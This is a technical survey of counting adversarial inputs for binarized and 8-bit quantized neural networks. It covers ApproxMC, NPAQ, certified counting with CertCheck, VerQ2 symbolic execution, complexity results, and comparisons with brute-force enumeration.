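Every round of ApproxMC calls the SAT solver hundreds of times, so a faster solver speeds up the whole count. Nearly all the variables in NPAQ's formulas come from encoding the neurons. Yang and colleagues extended CryptoMiniSat to accept a neuron as a single constraint, "v is true exactly when at least k of these n literals are true".

The solver keeps two counters for each neuron: T, the number of its literals that are already true, and U, the number that are still unassigned. Whenever one of the values changes, it applies these rules:

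- If v is unassigned, v must be true once T ≥ k, and false once T + U < k.
- If v is true and T + U = k, all the unassigned literals must be true. If T + U < k, there is a contradiction.
- If v is false and T = k − 1, all the unassigned literals must be false. If T ≥ k, there is a contradiction.

If the solver has set v to false for the neuron x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2 and then sets x₁ to true, T becomes 1, which is k − 1, so x₂ and x₃ must both be false. The solver infers this by comparing T with k − 1, whereas a clause encoding would propagate it through a chain of auxiliary variables.

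To learn from contradictions, modern SAT solvers need a clause that explains each inference. The new solver writes this clause only when needed. If v became true because k literals were true, the clause consists of v and the negations of those k literals. The neuron in the example would yield clauses such as "v or not x₁ or not x₂".

Jia and Rinard's solver already used counting rules like these, but its explanations included all the true literals, even when k of them were enough. It also did not support parity constraints, which a hashing-based counter needs. The new solver applies the clause and neuron rules first, then uses Gaussian elimination to derive what follows from the parity constraints.

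Yang and colleagues compared three approximate counters on the 960 robustness formulas that Ganak and PBCount had attempted. They used the same 5,000-second limit, with ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2. The average times below are calculated from the reported scores, as Ganak's were.

| Counter | Form of a neuron | Formulas counted | Average time when counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ApproxMC | Clauses | 770 | about 775 s |
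| ApproxMC-PB | Two pseudo-Boolean inequalities | 816 | about 285 s |
| ApproxMC-BNN | One native constraint | 868 | about 190 s |

The native counter solved 98 more formulas than the ordinary one, or 62 more if it also had to produce certificates. Its average time was lower even though that average includes harder formulas that ApproxMC could not finish.

The 92 formulas it did not finish are hard to count but easy to decide. The same solver determined whether a violating input exists for all 960 formulas, taking at most 75 seconds on each. For the 125 formulas with no such input, a counter needs only a proof that none exists to return an exact count of zero. In 2019, NPAQ timed out on only 26 robustness formulas, but its limit was 24 hours per formula, about 17 times the limit for the 92 above.

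### What the guarantee allows one to conclude

An (ε, δ) guarantee applies to a single estimate of a single count. With ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, if the estimate is c, the true count lies between c/1.8 and 1.8c with 80% confidence. If the estimate is 561 out of 5,051 images, the violation rate could be from 6.2% to 20%.

Comparing two networks requires two such statements. Let the estimates be c₁ and c₂, with c₂ the larger. The true count of the first network could be as high as 1.8c₁, and that of the second as low as c₂/1.8. The order is certain, given both statements, only if

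c₂/1.8 > 1.8c₁, or c₂/c₁ > 3.24

The confidence is also lower than 80%, since either statement may be false. Both hold with probability at least 60%, or at least 64% if the runs use independent random constraints.

The average estimates are 561 for the network with one hidden layer and 789 for the network with layers of 50 and 20, a difference of a factor of 1.41. If each average is treated as a single estimate at ε = 0.8, the true counts could lie between 312 and 1,010 for the first and between 438 and 1,420 for the second, so the network with the lower estimate could have twice as many adversarial inputs. Separating estimates this close requires ε below about 0.186. At ε = 0.18 the threshold is 487, nearly seven times its value at 0.8.

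The largest difference in the robustness table, between the first and last networks at five flips, is a factor of 1.74, well below the factor of 3.24. Baluta and colleagues also tested two versions of adversarial training, which retrains a network on adversarial inputs, on the four architectures after one and five passes over the training data. They report that the original network was more robust in 11 of the 16 comparisons and that the estimates confirm this. But the largest difference was a factor of 1.86 (518 against 961), so the guarantee does not establish which network is more robust in any of the 16.

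These figures, however, are averages over 30 images. If all 30 estimates are within a factor of 1.8 of the truth, their average is too. But each estimate has only a guaranteed 80% chance of being that close. If the estimates failed independently and as often as the guarantee allows, all 30 would be that close with a probability of about 0.1%.

A smaller δ solves this problem with little extra computation. Comparing two networks on 30 images takes 60 estimates. With δ = 1/300 for each, all 60 are within their error bounds with probability at least 80%. Yang and Meel's version then needs at most 19 rounds per estimate. Another option is a single formula whose models are pairs of an image number and a violating input near that image. Its count is the sum over all 30 images, so one run gives a guarantee for the average.

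Neither solution removes the factor of 3.24, because the guarantee allows all the estimates for one network to be too low and all those for the other to be too high.

Averaging does reduce random error. The runs with different ε and Yang and Meel's comparison with exact counts suggest typical errors of around 10%. If errors on different images are independent and not biased in one direction, the average of 30 estimates is off by only about 2%. Counting error is then very unlikely to explain a gap of 41%, and the network with 561 probably does have fewer adversarial inputs around these images. This conclusion is reasonable, but it relies on the counter's accuracy in practice, not on its (ε, δ) guarantee.

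The ranking might not hold for other images, because the published averages come without any measure of spread. If the standard deviation of the counts across images equaled their mean, the standard errors would be about 102 for the average of 561 and 144 for the average of 789. The gap of 228 would then be only about 1.3 times its own standard error, assuming the two sets of counts are independent. Reducing this uncertainty would require more images rather than more accurate counting.

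Timeouts make the averages at five flips even harder to compare. Counting timed out on 17 of the largest network's 30 images at that distance, so its average of 29 million presumably covers only the other 13. If the formulas that time out tend to have unusually high or low counts, the average is biased, and a smaller ε or δ does not correct that.

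## How to tell whether a count is right

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues compared NPAQ's estimates with BDD4BNN's exact counts on 120 regions, using four networks, ten images and radii 2, 3 and 4. NPAQ finished 115 of them. According to the paper, 89 estimates (77%) were within the permitted factor of 1.8 of the exact count, 19 were too high and 7 were too low. The guarantee for these settings is 80%.

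### Where the 26 misses came from

Chance seems to explain the shortfall. If every estimate had exactly an 80% chance of falling in range, 89 or fewer of 115 would do so about 27% of the time.

But many of the 115 estimates could not have missed, because NPAQ's counter, ApproxMC, returns the exact count when there are fewer violating inputs than its threshold. The same paper lists the largest radius without violations for each network and image, which shows that at least 36 of the 115 regions contain no violating input. The 26 misses therefore come from at most 79 estimates. If the miss rate were 20%, 79 estimates would produce 26 or more misses in only about one of 200 such experiments.

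The true miss rate should also be far below 20%. Typical errors in other tests of ApproxMC were around 10%, which is consistent with a rough calculation. If about 50 models remain in a cell and each survived independently, the standard deviation is about 7, or 14% of the mean. The median of nine such rounds is typically off by about 6%. Errors that reach the limits of the permitted range, 44% below or 80% above the true count, should almost never happen.

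One possible cause is that, for three or more flips, Baluta and colleagues divide by the size of the ball's outermost shell instead of the whole ball. On 100 pixels, the ball is only 3% larger than the shell at radius 3 and 4% larger at radius 4. At radius 2, both papers use the whole ball, but their averages for one network were still 875 and 1,806.

A difference in the property is a much better explanation. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues used the image's true class as the reference. Their 2023 version uses the class that the network predicts for the unchanged image, which they note matches NPAQ and differs from their earlier paper. The two definitions agree unless the network misclassifies the unchanged image. In the 2021 experiment, this happened for 14 of the 40 pairs of network and image, which affects about 40 of the 115 regions.

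The published counts for a 784-pixel network can be tested directly. At radius 2, only the images of a 1 and a 5 had any violations. The network read the 1 correctly but misread the 5 as a 3, and it classified every input near the 5 as either a 3 or a 5. The counts below for the 5 follow from the published average and the count for the 1.

| Image | Inputs not given the true class | Inputs not given the predicted class |
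|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49,016 | 49,016 |
| 5 | about 238,344 | about 69,377 |
| Each of the other eight | 0 | 0 |
| Average over ten images | 28,736 | about 11,839 |

NPAQ's average count was 12,083, which is 58% below the exact count that Zhang and colleagues compared it with but only 2% above the exact count for the property NPAQ was given.

This mismatch should make most of the misses too low, because the neighbours of a misread image usually get the same wrong class. The paper reports the opposite, 19 too high and 7 too low, although most of its averages show NPAQ below the exact count. The authors may have swapped the two numbers. They define the error as the exact count minus the estimate, divided by the estimate, so a positive error means the estimate is too low.

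The 2023 experiment used the same property for both tools. NPAQ finished 294 of 360 regions within eight hours each, and all 294 estimates were within 20% of the exact count. However, NPAQ's average was 0.6% to 7.4% higher than the exact one in all ten combinations of network and radius where the average was above zero, so averaging over more images may not remove the error completely.

A published count can be wrong even when the method is exact. For the network with hidden layers of 100 and 50, the 2021 paper gives an average of 3,968,609 violating inputs at radius 4. That is 97% of the ball, compared with 28% at radius 2 and 26% at radius 3. But the paper's table of safe radii shows that for four of the ten images, at most 3% of the radius-4 ball violates the property, so the average cannot be above 68%. The leading 3 is probably a typo, because without it the number would be 968,609,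 or 23.7%, which fits the other radii.

Brute force could have revealed the mismatch at the start. A program can run a 100-pixel network on every image in a radius-2 ball and count the violations under each definition in seconds.

### What a certificate records

Comparing two tools works only where both can finish, and a bug could still affect cases that nobody compared. A certificate lets an independent program check each run separately. Tan and colleagues built the first such system for approximate counting. It combines a general proof of ApproxMC's guarantee, written in Isabelle/HOL, with CertCheck, a program that checks what the counter did in a particular run.

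For each round, the certificate contains the number m of parity constraints at which the counter stopped, and two lists of models. With the usual threshold of 73, CertCheck verifies that:

- m lies between 1 and one less than the number of input bits;
- with m − 1 constraints, the certificate lists at least 73 models that differ in their input bits;
- with m constraints, it lists fewer than 73 such models, and no others exist.

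Adding a constraint cannot increase the number of models, so these conditions establish that m is the smallest number that works. CertCheck does not need information about how the counter found m.

A program can easily check a listed model by substituting its values into the formula, but it is harder to establish that no other models exist. Suppose a cell has 50 models and a faulty solver stops after 30. All 30 are genuine, but the estimate is 40% too low. To rule this out, one adds clauses that exclude the listed models and uses the solver to prove that the resulting formula has no models. In the first round of the example by Tan and colleagues, this means excluding 51 models.

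Such a proof is a list of clauses ending with the empty clause, which no assignment satisfies. A simple check must show that each clause follows from the formula and the earlier clauses. The program assumes that all the clause's literals are false and propagates the consequences until it reaches a contradiction. A run with nine rounds needs nine of these proofs, although the counter may call its solver thousands of times.

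Parity constraints make the proofs long if the solver has to justify every step with ordinary clauses. Tan and colleagues therefore added steps that combine parity constraints directly, which made the proofs 30 times smaller on average. A second checker, which has been proved correct down to its machine code, verifies these proofs.

### Correct up to the randomness

A certificate shows that the counter followed the algorithm on the random bits it received, but not that a particular estimate is close to the true count. For 100 input bits and nine rounds, a trusted source supplies 89,991 random bits. The counter and the checker both derive the parity constraints from these bits, so the counter cannot substitute constraints that would favor a particular result.

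Tan and colleagues proved that, however faulty the counter, CertCheck accepts a count outside the permitted factor with probability at most δ over the random choice of bits. This assumes that the bits are uniformly random and that nobody selects among runs. Someone who repeated the count with new bits until the answer looked good could present a valid certificate for that answer.

On 1,896 general counting problems, ApproxMC solved 1,211 without producing certificates and 1,202 when it produced them. CertCheck fully verified 1,018 of the 1,202 under the same limits of 5,000 seconds and 16 GB. It took 4.6 times as long as the counter on average, and most of its failures happened because it ran out of memory.

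The project also found three faults that neither the developers nor users had reported. CryptoMiniSat, the solver inside ApproxMC, had a bug in its handling of parity constraints that its usual tests on random formulas could not find. The counter's random bits were slightly biased, and some random seeds sent it into an infinite loop. The developers have fixed all three.

### Certified counts for binarized networks

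This system worked poorly on networks at first. The counter finished 663 of the 960 robustness formulas from the experiments of Baluta and colleagues and produced a certificate for each, but CertCheck could verify only 41 of those certificates.

The auxiliary variables are the main reason. A certificate must give the value of every variable in each listed model, and nine rounds can list about 1,300 models. For a formula with 3.5 million variables, that is more than four billion values. If the solver accepts each neuron as a single constraint, the same network needs only about 500 variables, and the certificate shrinks to well under a million values.

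Yang and colleagues extended both the counter and the checkers to such native constraints. The proof format now has a step that derives a clause from a neuron. In their example, the neuron's output x₄ is true exactly when x₁ + ¬x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2. Once the solver has established that x₄ is false, it can derive "not x₁ or not x₃". To check this step, the checker assumes that x₁ and x₃ are both true. The sum is then at least 2, so x₄ must be true, which is a contradiction.

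| Form of a neuron | Counted, with a certificate | Fully verified |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses | 663 of 960 | 41 |
| Native constraint | 832 of 960 | 827 |

Yang and colleagues report that counting and checking together were 218 times faster on average. This average covers only the formulas that both versions fully verified, at most 41, so it is weak evidence about the harder ones. The rise in the share of formulas fully verified, from 4% to 86%, is more useful.

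Running the benchmarks through the certification system also exposed a bug in the new solver, which Yang and colleagues corrected. When a neuron's output is false, the solver rewrites the constraint in terms of the negated literals. If x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2 is false, the constraint becomes ¬x₁ + ¬x₂ + ¬x₃ ≥ 2. The solver also keeps lists of literals to watch, so that it can update its totals whenever a variable gets a value. The faulty version did not negate the literals in those lists. After x₁ became true, for example, it could add one to the number of true literals although ¬x₁ had just become false. It then drew wrong conclusions about other neurons. Yang and colleagues write that the bug would have been hard to find by ordinary testing.

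### What certificates do not cover

A certificate starts from the formula. Several steps connect that formula to the system someone wants to use, and an error in any of them can produce a certified count of the wrong thing.

The first step to check is the export of the weights. Yang and colleagues define a neuron with a whole-number bias, but training produces real-valued constants, so a program must compute each neuron's threshold before the certified part begins. Suppose the exact bound for a neuron with 100 inputs is 50, and floating-point error turns it into 50.0000001. Rounding up gives 51, and the encoded neuron is then wrong on every input with exactly 50 true literals, about 8% of all inputs.

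The encoder then writes the formula. NPAQ has 4,600 lines of Python and C++ and uses an outside library for the cardinality constraints. The proof that the encoding preserves the count does not cover this code. Native constraints make this step much simpler.

The 2023 comparison is a published test of the encoder, because NPAQ and the BDD tool build their representations differently. It makes a large encoding error unlikely on those networks, but an error that affected 5% of the violating inputs would be hard to distinguish from the counter's own error. The tools also share some steps. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues trained their networks on the platform that came with NPAQ and translated neurons into cardinality constraints in a similar way. A mistake in a shared step would not show up as a disagreement.

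The property can be wrong even if all the software is correct. For the 784-pixel network above, a certifying counter could have issued valid certificates for estimates of both 11,839 and 28,736. Someone has to read the property's definition to tell which estimate answers the question.

Finally, the deployed program may compute something different from the formula, for example because it breaks ties differently or uses different arithmetic for the output scores. It also has to turn a camera image into the black and white pixels that the formula takes as input.

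An engineer can test the export, the encoder and the arithmetic together by running the deployed program on inputs from the region and comparing its answers with the classes the formula assigns, which a solver can compute once the input bits are fixed. If the two agree on 1,000 randomly chosen inputs, they differ on less than about 0.3% of the region, with 95% confidence. That is a useful check on a violation rate of 10%, but not on a rate of one in a million.

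## Counting for networks with more than one bit per number

The output of a neuron in a binarized network depends only on how many of its literals are true. With 8 bits per number, each input contributes a different amount to the sum, and the neuron outputs a number instead of a single bit. Cardinality constraints and their grid-shaped diagrams don't describe this kind of neuron, so counting requires other methods.

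The main tool for counting on these networks is VerQ2, which Downing and colleagues describe as the first quantitative verifier for quantized networks with more than one bit per number. It appeared in the proceedings of the December 2024 International Conference on Formal Engineering Methods. Downing had outlined the method in July 2023 in *Quantitative Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, as part of a plan for a doctoral thesis.

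### Rounding and saturation as integer inequalities

All of VerQ2's experiments use the 8-bit format with four fractional bits from the first section. Every value is therefore a whole number of sixteenths, from −128 to 127, and every product a whole number of 256ths. Let e be a neuron's weighted sum in units of 1/256, including the bias, which must first be multiplied by 16 to match. The network rounds e to the nearest sixteenth, and ties go up. If r is the rounded value in sixteenths, then

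r = n exactly when 16n − 8 ≤ e < 16n + 8

Comparisons with r become comparisons with e in the same way:

- r < n exactly when e < 16n − 8
- r ≤ n exactly when e < 16n + 8
- r > n exactly when e ≥ 16n + 8
- r ≥ n exactly when e ≥ 16n − 8

For d fractional bits, 2ᵈ replaces 16 and 2ᵈ⁻¹ replaces 8. The formula for the network then contains only whole numbers, additions and multiplications by constants, with no rounding operation.

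The first section had a neuron with the single input 2.75 and weight 0.4375, or 44 and 7 as integers. Give it a second input of 0.5 with weight −1.25 (8 and −20) and a bias of 0.1875 (3). The sum is

e = 44 · 7 − 8 · 20 + 3 · 16 = 308 − 160 + 48 = 196

Since 184 ≤ 196 < 200, r is 12, and the neuron outputs 0.75. In exact arithmetic the result would be 0.765625.

Hidden neurons in these networks apply the function ReLU, which replaces negative values with 0. The format also caps the result at 127 sixteenths, or 7.9375. Together these rules give three cases:

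- If e < 8, the output is 0.
- If 8 ≤ e < 2,024, the output is the n that satisfies 16n − 8 ≤ e < 16n + 8.
- If e ≥ 2,024, the output is 127.

Output neurons have no ReLU, so their lower limit is −128, which they reach when e < −2,040.

The inequalities hold only for this rounding rule. Some hardware rounds ties to the nearest even number, which gives 0 for e = 8, while VerQ2 gives 1. If the sums are spread evenly, the two rules differ on about one sum in 32, so the inequalities have to use the same rule as the deployed program.

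### Following every path through the network

VerQ2 uses symbolic execution, a technique from software testing that runs a program on unknown inputs and follows every branch that some input could take. It works as follows:

1. Count the inputs in the region.
2. Take the next neuron, layer by layer, and write its sum e in terms of the inputs and the earlier neurons' values.
3. For each of the three cases, use the solver Z3 to check whether any input in the region satisfies it together with all the choices made so far. Drop the case if none does. Keep it if Z3 cannot tell.
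4. Follow each remaining case separately. In the middle case, introduce a new integer variable n for the neuron's output, with the two inequalities that tie it to e.
5. After the last output neuron, count the inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path and violate the property.
6. Add up the counts of all the paths.

The total is correct because each input follows exactly one path. The new variables do not increase the count, because for any e only one whole number n satisfies both inequalities.

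A toy network shows the procedure. It has one input x between −1 and 1, represented by an integer X from −16 to 16. Its hidden neuron has weight 1.25 and bias −0.25, so e = 20X − 64. The score for class 0 is always 0.4375, or 7/16, and the score for class 1 is the hidden neuron's output. The property is that the network returns class 0, and ties go to class 0.

When X ≤ 3, the hidden neuron outputs 0 and the scores are 7 and 0, so there are no violations. Saturation would require X ≥ 105, which is impossible. For X from 4 to 16, a violation needs n ≥ 8, which means e ≥ 120 and so X ≥ 10. Seven of the 33 inputs, X = 10 to 16, therefore violate the property. A tool that ignored rounding would report eight, because at X = 9 the exact score for class 1 is 7.25 sixteenths, which the network rounds down to 7, producing a tie.

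The toy network has three neurons with three cases each, which gives 27 conceivable paths, of which two are possible. The largest networks that Downing and colleagues tested on medical data have 72 neurons, so the worst case is 3⁷², or about 2 × 10³⁴ paths. The method is practical only because a small region rules out most of the cases.

Z3's feasibility checks take most of the time, so Downing and colleagues added two shortcuts to reduce them. The first tracks what is known about the sign of each value. If a neuron in the second layer has only negative weights and a negative bias, its sum must be negative, because the first layer's outputs are never below 0. The neuron therefore always outputs 0, and the tool needs neither a solver call nor an extra condition on the path. The second shortcut reuses inputs already found to satisfy the path so far. Each such input must also satisfy one of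 the three new cases, so the tool can accept that case without another check.

On networks trained on the Iris dataset, which has four flower measurements and three species, the shortcuts helped more as the networks grew. The gain was smaller on networks with more inputs, averaging a factor of 1.43 on Parkinson's data and 1.13 on breast-cancer data. One likely reason is that the first shortcut applies only when the sign of a neuron's sum is known, and it usually isn't when the neuron has weights of both signs.

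### Two ways of counting

VerQ2 counts the region in step 1 with ABC, a counter that builds a finite automaton, and counts the violations in step 5 with a different method. The automaton reads the variables' binary digits and accepts exactly the strings that encode a solution. A program can count the accepted strings state by state, much as it counts the models of a decision diagram node by node. When the region only limits each input to a range, the automaton stays small however many inputs there are. ABC took 0.01 seconds on every region in the Iris tests, while listing the inputs one at a time with Z3 took 80 seconds when all four measurements could vary by 0.2.

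The formula at the end of a path is much more complicated, because each neuron's inequalities link many variables. An automaton that checks a weighted sum digit by digit needs different states for different carries, and checking several neurons together multiplies the number of states. VerQ2 therefore lists the solutions one at a time. It gets a violating input from Z3, excludes it, and repeats until there are no more. Listing the seven violations of the toy network takes eight solver calls. The tool lists the violating inputs rather than the correctly classified ones because the list is short when violations are rare.

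Downing and colleagues compared both methods on 16 Iris networks, with ten regions each. In each region, two of the four measurements could each take any of 17 values, so there were only 289 inputs. The averages for each group come from the published figures for individual networks.

| Networks | Regions | Exact by listing | Exact by ABC | Average time, listing | Average time, ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
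| One hidden layer | 60 | 60 | 33 | 18 s | 507 s |
| Two or three hidden layers | 100 | 75 | 100 | 67 s | 120 s |

They chose listing because it was faster on every network. For the deeper networks, though, ABC is the better choice for exact counts, since it finished all 100 regions while listing gave no exact count for 25. Those 25 failures were probably not all timeouts. On the network with two layers of 35 neurons, listing gave an exact count for only three of ten regions but ran for 111 seconds on average, well below the 600-second limit. Listing also ends when Z3 returns "unknown", which would explain the short runs.

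Two other counters, Barvinok and LattE, failed to solve even simple formulas from the ends of paths within an hour. The algorithm behind both is fast when the number of variables is fixed, but here every neuron in its middle case adds a variable.

### What an unfinished run still proves

Every violating input on the list is real and appears only once, so if a run stops early with M of them, the true count is at least M. Downing and colleagues define robustness as the share of the region that keeps the correct class, so for a region of N inputs it is at most 1 − M/N. In one region of 3,855,122,432 inputs, the tool had found 10,179 violations when it stopped, so the robustness there is at most 0.9999974.

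This bound can show that a network is bad but never that it is good, because the true robustness in that region could be far lower. A run that stops before it finds any violation gives an uninformative upper bound of 1. Counting the correctly classified inputs instead would let an unfinished run give a lower bound on robustness, which a safety argument needs, but listing those inputs would take billions of solver calls.

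### Results on the Parkinson's networks

The 160 Parkinson's regions from the first section belong to 16 networks, with ten regions each. Six networks have one hidden layer of 20 to 70 neurons, six have two layers of 10 to 35 neurons each, and four have three layers of 5 to 20 neurons each. The largest has 2,137 weights and biases, compared with 51,410 in the largest binarized network that Baluta and colleagues tested. In each region, 11 of the 22 measurements could vary by up to 0.2 in either direction. The time limit was 30 minutes.

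| Result | Regions | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, no violations | 114 | 56 s |
| Exact, at least one violation | 5 | 74 s |
| Bound only | 41 | 1,088 s |

VerQ2 thus gave an exact answer for 119 of the 160 regions, in roughly a thousandth of the time it would take to run every input. But a yes/no verifier could have settled 114 of the 119, and VerQ2 counted only five of the 46 regions outside those 114.

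In one of the five, exact counting found 374 misclassified inputs in a region of 2,951,578,112, or about one in 7.9 million. The region's size equals 7⁸ × 8³, which is consistent with seven possible values for eight of the measurements and eight possible values for the other three.

### Translating the network as a program

*QuantifyML* (Usman, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2021) works for decision trees, neural networks and any other model that can be written in C. It translates a trained model into a C program, which the program checker CBMC turns into a CNF formula. A projected model counter, either the exact projMC or the approximate ApproxMC, then counts the inputs that lead to each output.

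In one experiment, networks learned to recognise properties of graphs with four nodes, which take 16 input bits. One property was "strict order", a kind of ranking in which some items may be incomparable. In the test set, 92% of the graphs that the network accepted were strict orders, but over all 65,536 graphs the figure was 5.35%. Only 219 graphs of this size are strict orders, so the network accepted roughly 3,900 others. The test-set figure was much higher because about half of the test graphs were strict orders.

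In a second experiment, Usman and colleagues used ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones how to turn to avoid collisions. They trained a smaller four-layer network to imitate one of the original ACAS Xu networks, and checked nine safety properties with ApproxMC. Eight of the checks finished within the 5,000-second limit. The table compares the results of five of these with those from a test set of 162,096 inputs.

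| Property | Test inputs in the region | Of these, violations | Counted violations | Counted non-violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 228 | 0 | 9.00 × 10⁹³ | 2.50 × 10⁹⁴ |
| 3 | 0 | – | 3.37 × 10⁶⁷ | 1.32 × 10⁶⁵ |
| 4 | 0 | – | 1.18 × 10⁷⁴ | 0 |
| 5 | 4,063 | 1 | 0 | 2.25 × 10⁸⁶ |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 4.24 × 10⁷³ | 8.62 × 10⁷⁴ |

For property 4, the counter found that the network violates the property on every input in the region, although the test set had no inputs there. The results for property 5 are inconsistent, because the counter found no violations but at least one test input violates the property. The C program may compute slightly different values from the original network, or its region may have slightly different bounds, which could explain the inconsistency.

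The violation rates also depend on how the inputs are represented. ACAS Xu takes five inputs, and counts near 10⁹⁴ are possible only if each is a 64-bit floating-point number. These numbers are much closer together near zero, and about half of them are between −1 and 1. The 26% violation rate for property 1 therefore gives tiny input values far more weight than sampling uniformly from the physical range would. Fixed-point inputs do not have this problem because their values are evenly spaced.

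QuantifyML could not analyse networks with more than 16 input bits on the graph problem, or any network for the MNIST handwritten digits. Changing the MNIST network's weights from floating-point numbers to integers did not help. Fixing 10% of the pixels cut the number of variables and clauses by about half, but the counters still did not finish. QuantifyML did handle a decision tree on the same 784-pixel images, so the difficulty comes mainly from the network's arithmetic rather than the number of pixels.

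### Counters for bit-vector formulas

A quantized network can also be written as a formula over bit-vectors, which are integers of fixed width, and several counters now accept such formulas directly. *CSB* (2026) replaces each operation with a small circuit and passes the result to Ganak or ApproxMC. Multiplication needs the largest circuits. A multiplier for two w-bit numbers adds up w² partial products, which is 64 at 8 bits, 256 at 16 bits and 4,096 at 64 bits. In a binarized network, the product of a weight and an input is a single literal. The largest Parkinson's network has 2,065 weights and would need up to 132,160 partial products at 8 bits, although an encoder can leave out those for the zero bits of a known weight.

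CSB keeps the count correct by defining every auxiliary variable in both directions. Its developers switched off the underlying solver's simplifications because some can change the number of solutions. The approximate mode counted 640 of 661 test formulas, compared with 418 for the exact mode and 111 for an earlier approximate tool. Preprocessing the formulas with a program that looks for a small set of variables that determine the rest made a large difference. For a network, this set is the input bits.

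*Approximate SMT Counting Beyond Discrete Domains* presents a tool called pact that also accepts formulas mixing bit-vectors with floating-point or real numbers. In principle, pact could count the violations of a network that has 8-bit inputs but computes in floating point. Using random parity constraints, it counted 456 of 3,119 formulas. With random constraints that multiply whole numbers instead of combining single bits, it counted at most 40, partly because solvers slow down quickly as numbers get wider. The average error was about 3% on 64 formulas with known counts.

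Neither tool comes with results for neural networks. The CSB formulas come from fields such as software reliability and cryptography and average 22 variables and 205 constraints. A network's formula would need thousands of multiplications.

A yes/no verifier can also be used for counting. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023), Marzari and colleagues split the input region into pieces and run a verifier on each. A piece with no violations adds nothing to the count, a piece where every input is a violation adds its full size, and any other piece is split again. Marzari and colleagues note that any verifier works. One candidate for quantized networks is EQV, from *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2023), which models rounding and saturation. EQV first propagates ranges of values through the network, and starts a slower exact search only if the ranges are too loose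 to give an answer.

### How the cost grows with the number of bits

VerQ2 has three branches per neuron at any bit width, so its worst-case number of paths stays the same, but the lists of violations at the ends of the paths can grow enormously. If the Parkinson's network with 374 violations used 16-bit numbers with eight fractional bits, each free measurement would have about 103 possible values instead of seven or eight, and the region would grow from three billion inputs to about 10²². At the same violation rate, there would be about 2 × 10¹⁵ violations to list. Approximate counters can handle large counts, but the formulas they work on grow roughly with the square of the bit width.

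Giacobbe and colleagues showed that adding bits can make a robust network vulnerable or a vulnerable one robust, so one also cannot count at a convenient bit width and apply the result to another.

Most complexity-theoretic results about quantized networks concern decision problems. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, classify the problem of deciding whether some input in a region leads to a bad output. *Lecture Notes on Verifying Graph Neural Networks* (2025) reports a related result for networks whose input is a graph. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, examines the search for an unknown trigger whose pixels come from a finite set of values. The main results on counting, by Marzari and colleagues and by Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) in *Model Interpretability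 through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, are not about quantized arithmetic.

| Problem | Question | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Network already in a finite-width format | Decide | NP-complete |
| Width given as a number, property made of linear inequalities | Decide | NP-complete |
| Width given as a number, property about single bits, fixed point | Decide | PSPACE-complete |
| The same with general floating point | Decide | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |
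| Graph network, numbers of n bits with n written in unary | Decide | PSPACE-complete |
| Does a trigger exist that works on every input? | Decide | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| One neuron with rational weights and 0/1 inputs | Count | #P-complete |
| ReLU network with rational weights and 0/1 inputs | Count | #P-complete |

The first row covers an ordinary 8-bit network, which is therefore in the same class as a binarized one. A program can guess an input, run the network on it and check the output, all in polynomial time. The third row contains PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, only because the property may refer to single bits and the number of bits per value is also part of the problem, written as an ordinary number. A seven-digit number can specify a million bits per value, so an input may be far longer than the description of the network. Henzinger, Lechner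 and Žikelić proved PSPACE-hardness in 2021. Alsmann and colleagues write that others have misread this result as showing that quantization itself makes verification harder.

Wurm's trigger problem is harder than checking robustness because it requires deciding whether any single trigger works for all inputs. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no procedure can solve the problem with a polynomial number of robustness checks.

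The number of bits per weight affects how hard counting is even for a single neuron with 0/1 inputs. If all weights are +1 or −1, the number of inputs that switch the neuron on is a sum of binomial coefficients. For arbitrary rational weights, Barceló and colleagues show that computing this number is #P-complete. Deciding whether any such input exists is still easy, because only one input needs checking, the one with a 1 wherever the weight is positive and a 0 elsewhere.

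Counting for a single neuron is easy again when the weights have eight bits. A program can process the inputs one at a time, keeping a table of how many settings produce each partial sum. For 100 inputs, the table has about 25,500 entries and the count takes about 2.5 million additions. At 16 bits it takes about 655 million, because each extra bit doubles the table. For a layer, the table would need an entry for every combination of the neurons' partial sums. The same growth makes decision diagrams impractical for wide layers.

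Exact counting for whole networks is #P-hard at 8 bits, just as it is at one. The hardness proof that Alsmann and colleagues use turns a CNF formula into a ReLU network with weights such as 1 and ½. The network accepts exactly the inputs that encode a satisfying assignment, with one input per assignment, so counting the accepted inputs counts the satisfying assignments. In this proof, the number of bits grows slightly with the formula because one neuron adds up all the clauses. If a tree of small ANDs replaces that neuron, every sum fits into the 8-bit format with four fractional bits.

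## Enumeration and random sampling as rivals

Counting tools compete with two much simpler methods. A program can run the network on every input in the region, which gives the exact count, or on a random sample of inputs, which gives an estimate of the violation rate. Neither needs a formula, and both work on any network a computer can run.

### The cost of trying every input

In *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021), Jia and Rinard timed enumeration on networks for ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones. These networks take five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed. Jia and Rinard added a step that rounds each number to the nearest value on a fixed grid before it reaches the network. The grid has 32 distances, 41 values for each of two angles and four for each of two speeds, so the network can receive only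 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 different inputs.

A single CPU core ran a network with five hidden layers of 50 neurons on all of these inputs in 0.384 seconds. A network with seven hidden layers of 100 neurons took 0.866 seconds, or about a million inputs per second. This larger network has 61,705 weights and biases, more than the 51,410 in the largest binarized network that Baluta and colleagues tested. A binarized network should run at least as fast. For the largest one, a program processes only about 1,000 64-bit words per image, each with an XNOR, a bit count and an addition.

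At a million inputs per second, enumerating the 5,051 images within two flips of a 100-pixel image takes five milliseconds. Enumerating the 79.4 million images within five flips takes 79 seconds and also gives the counts for all smaller radii. NPAQ, the approximate tool of Baluta and colleagues, did not finish within 24 hours on 17 of the 30 five-flip formulas for the largest network.

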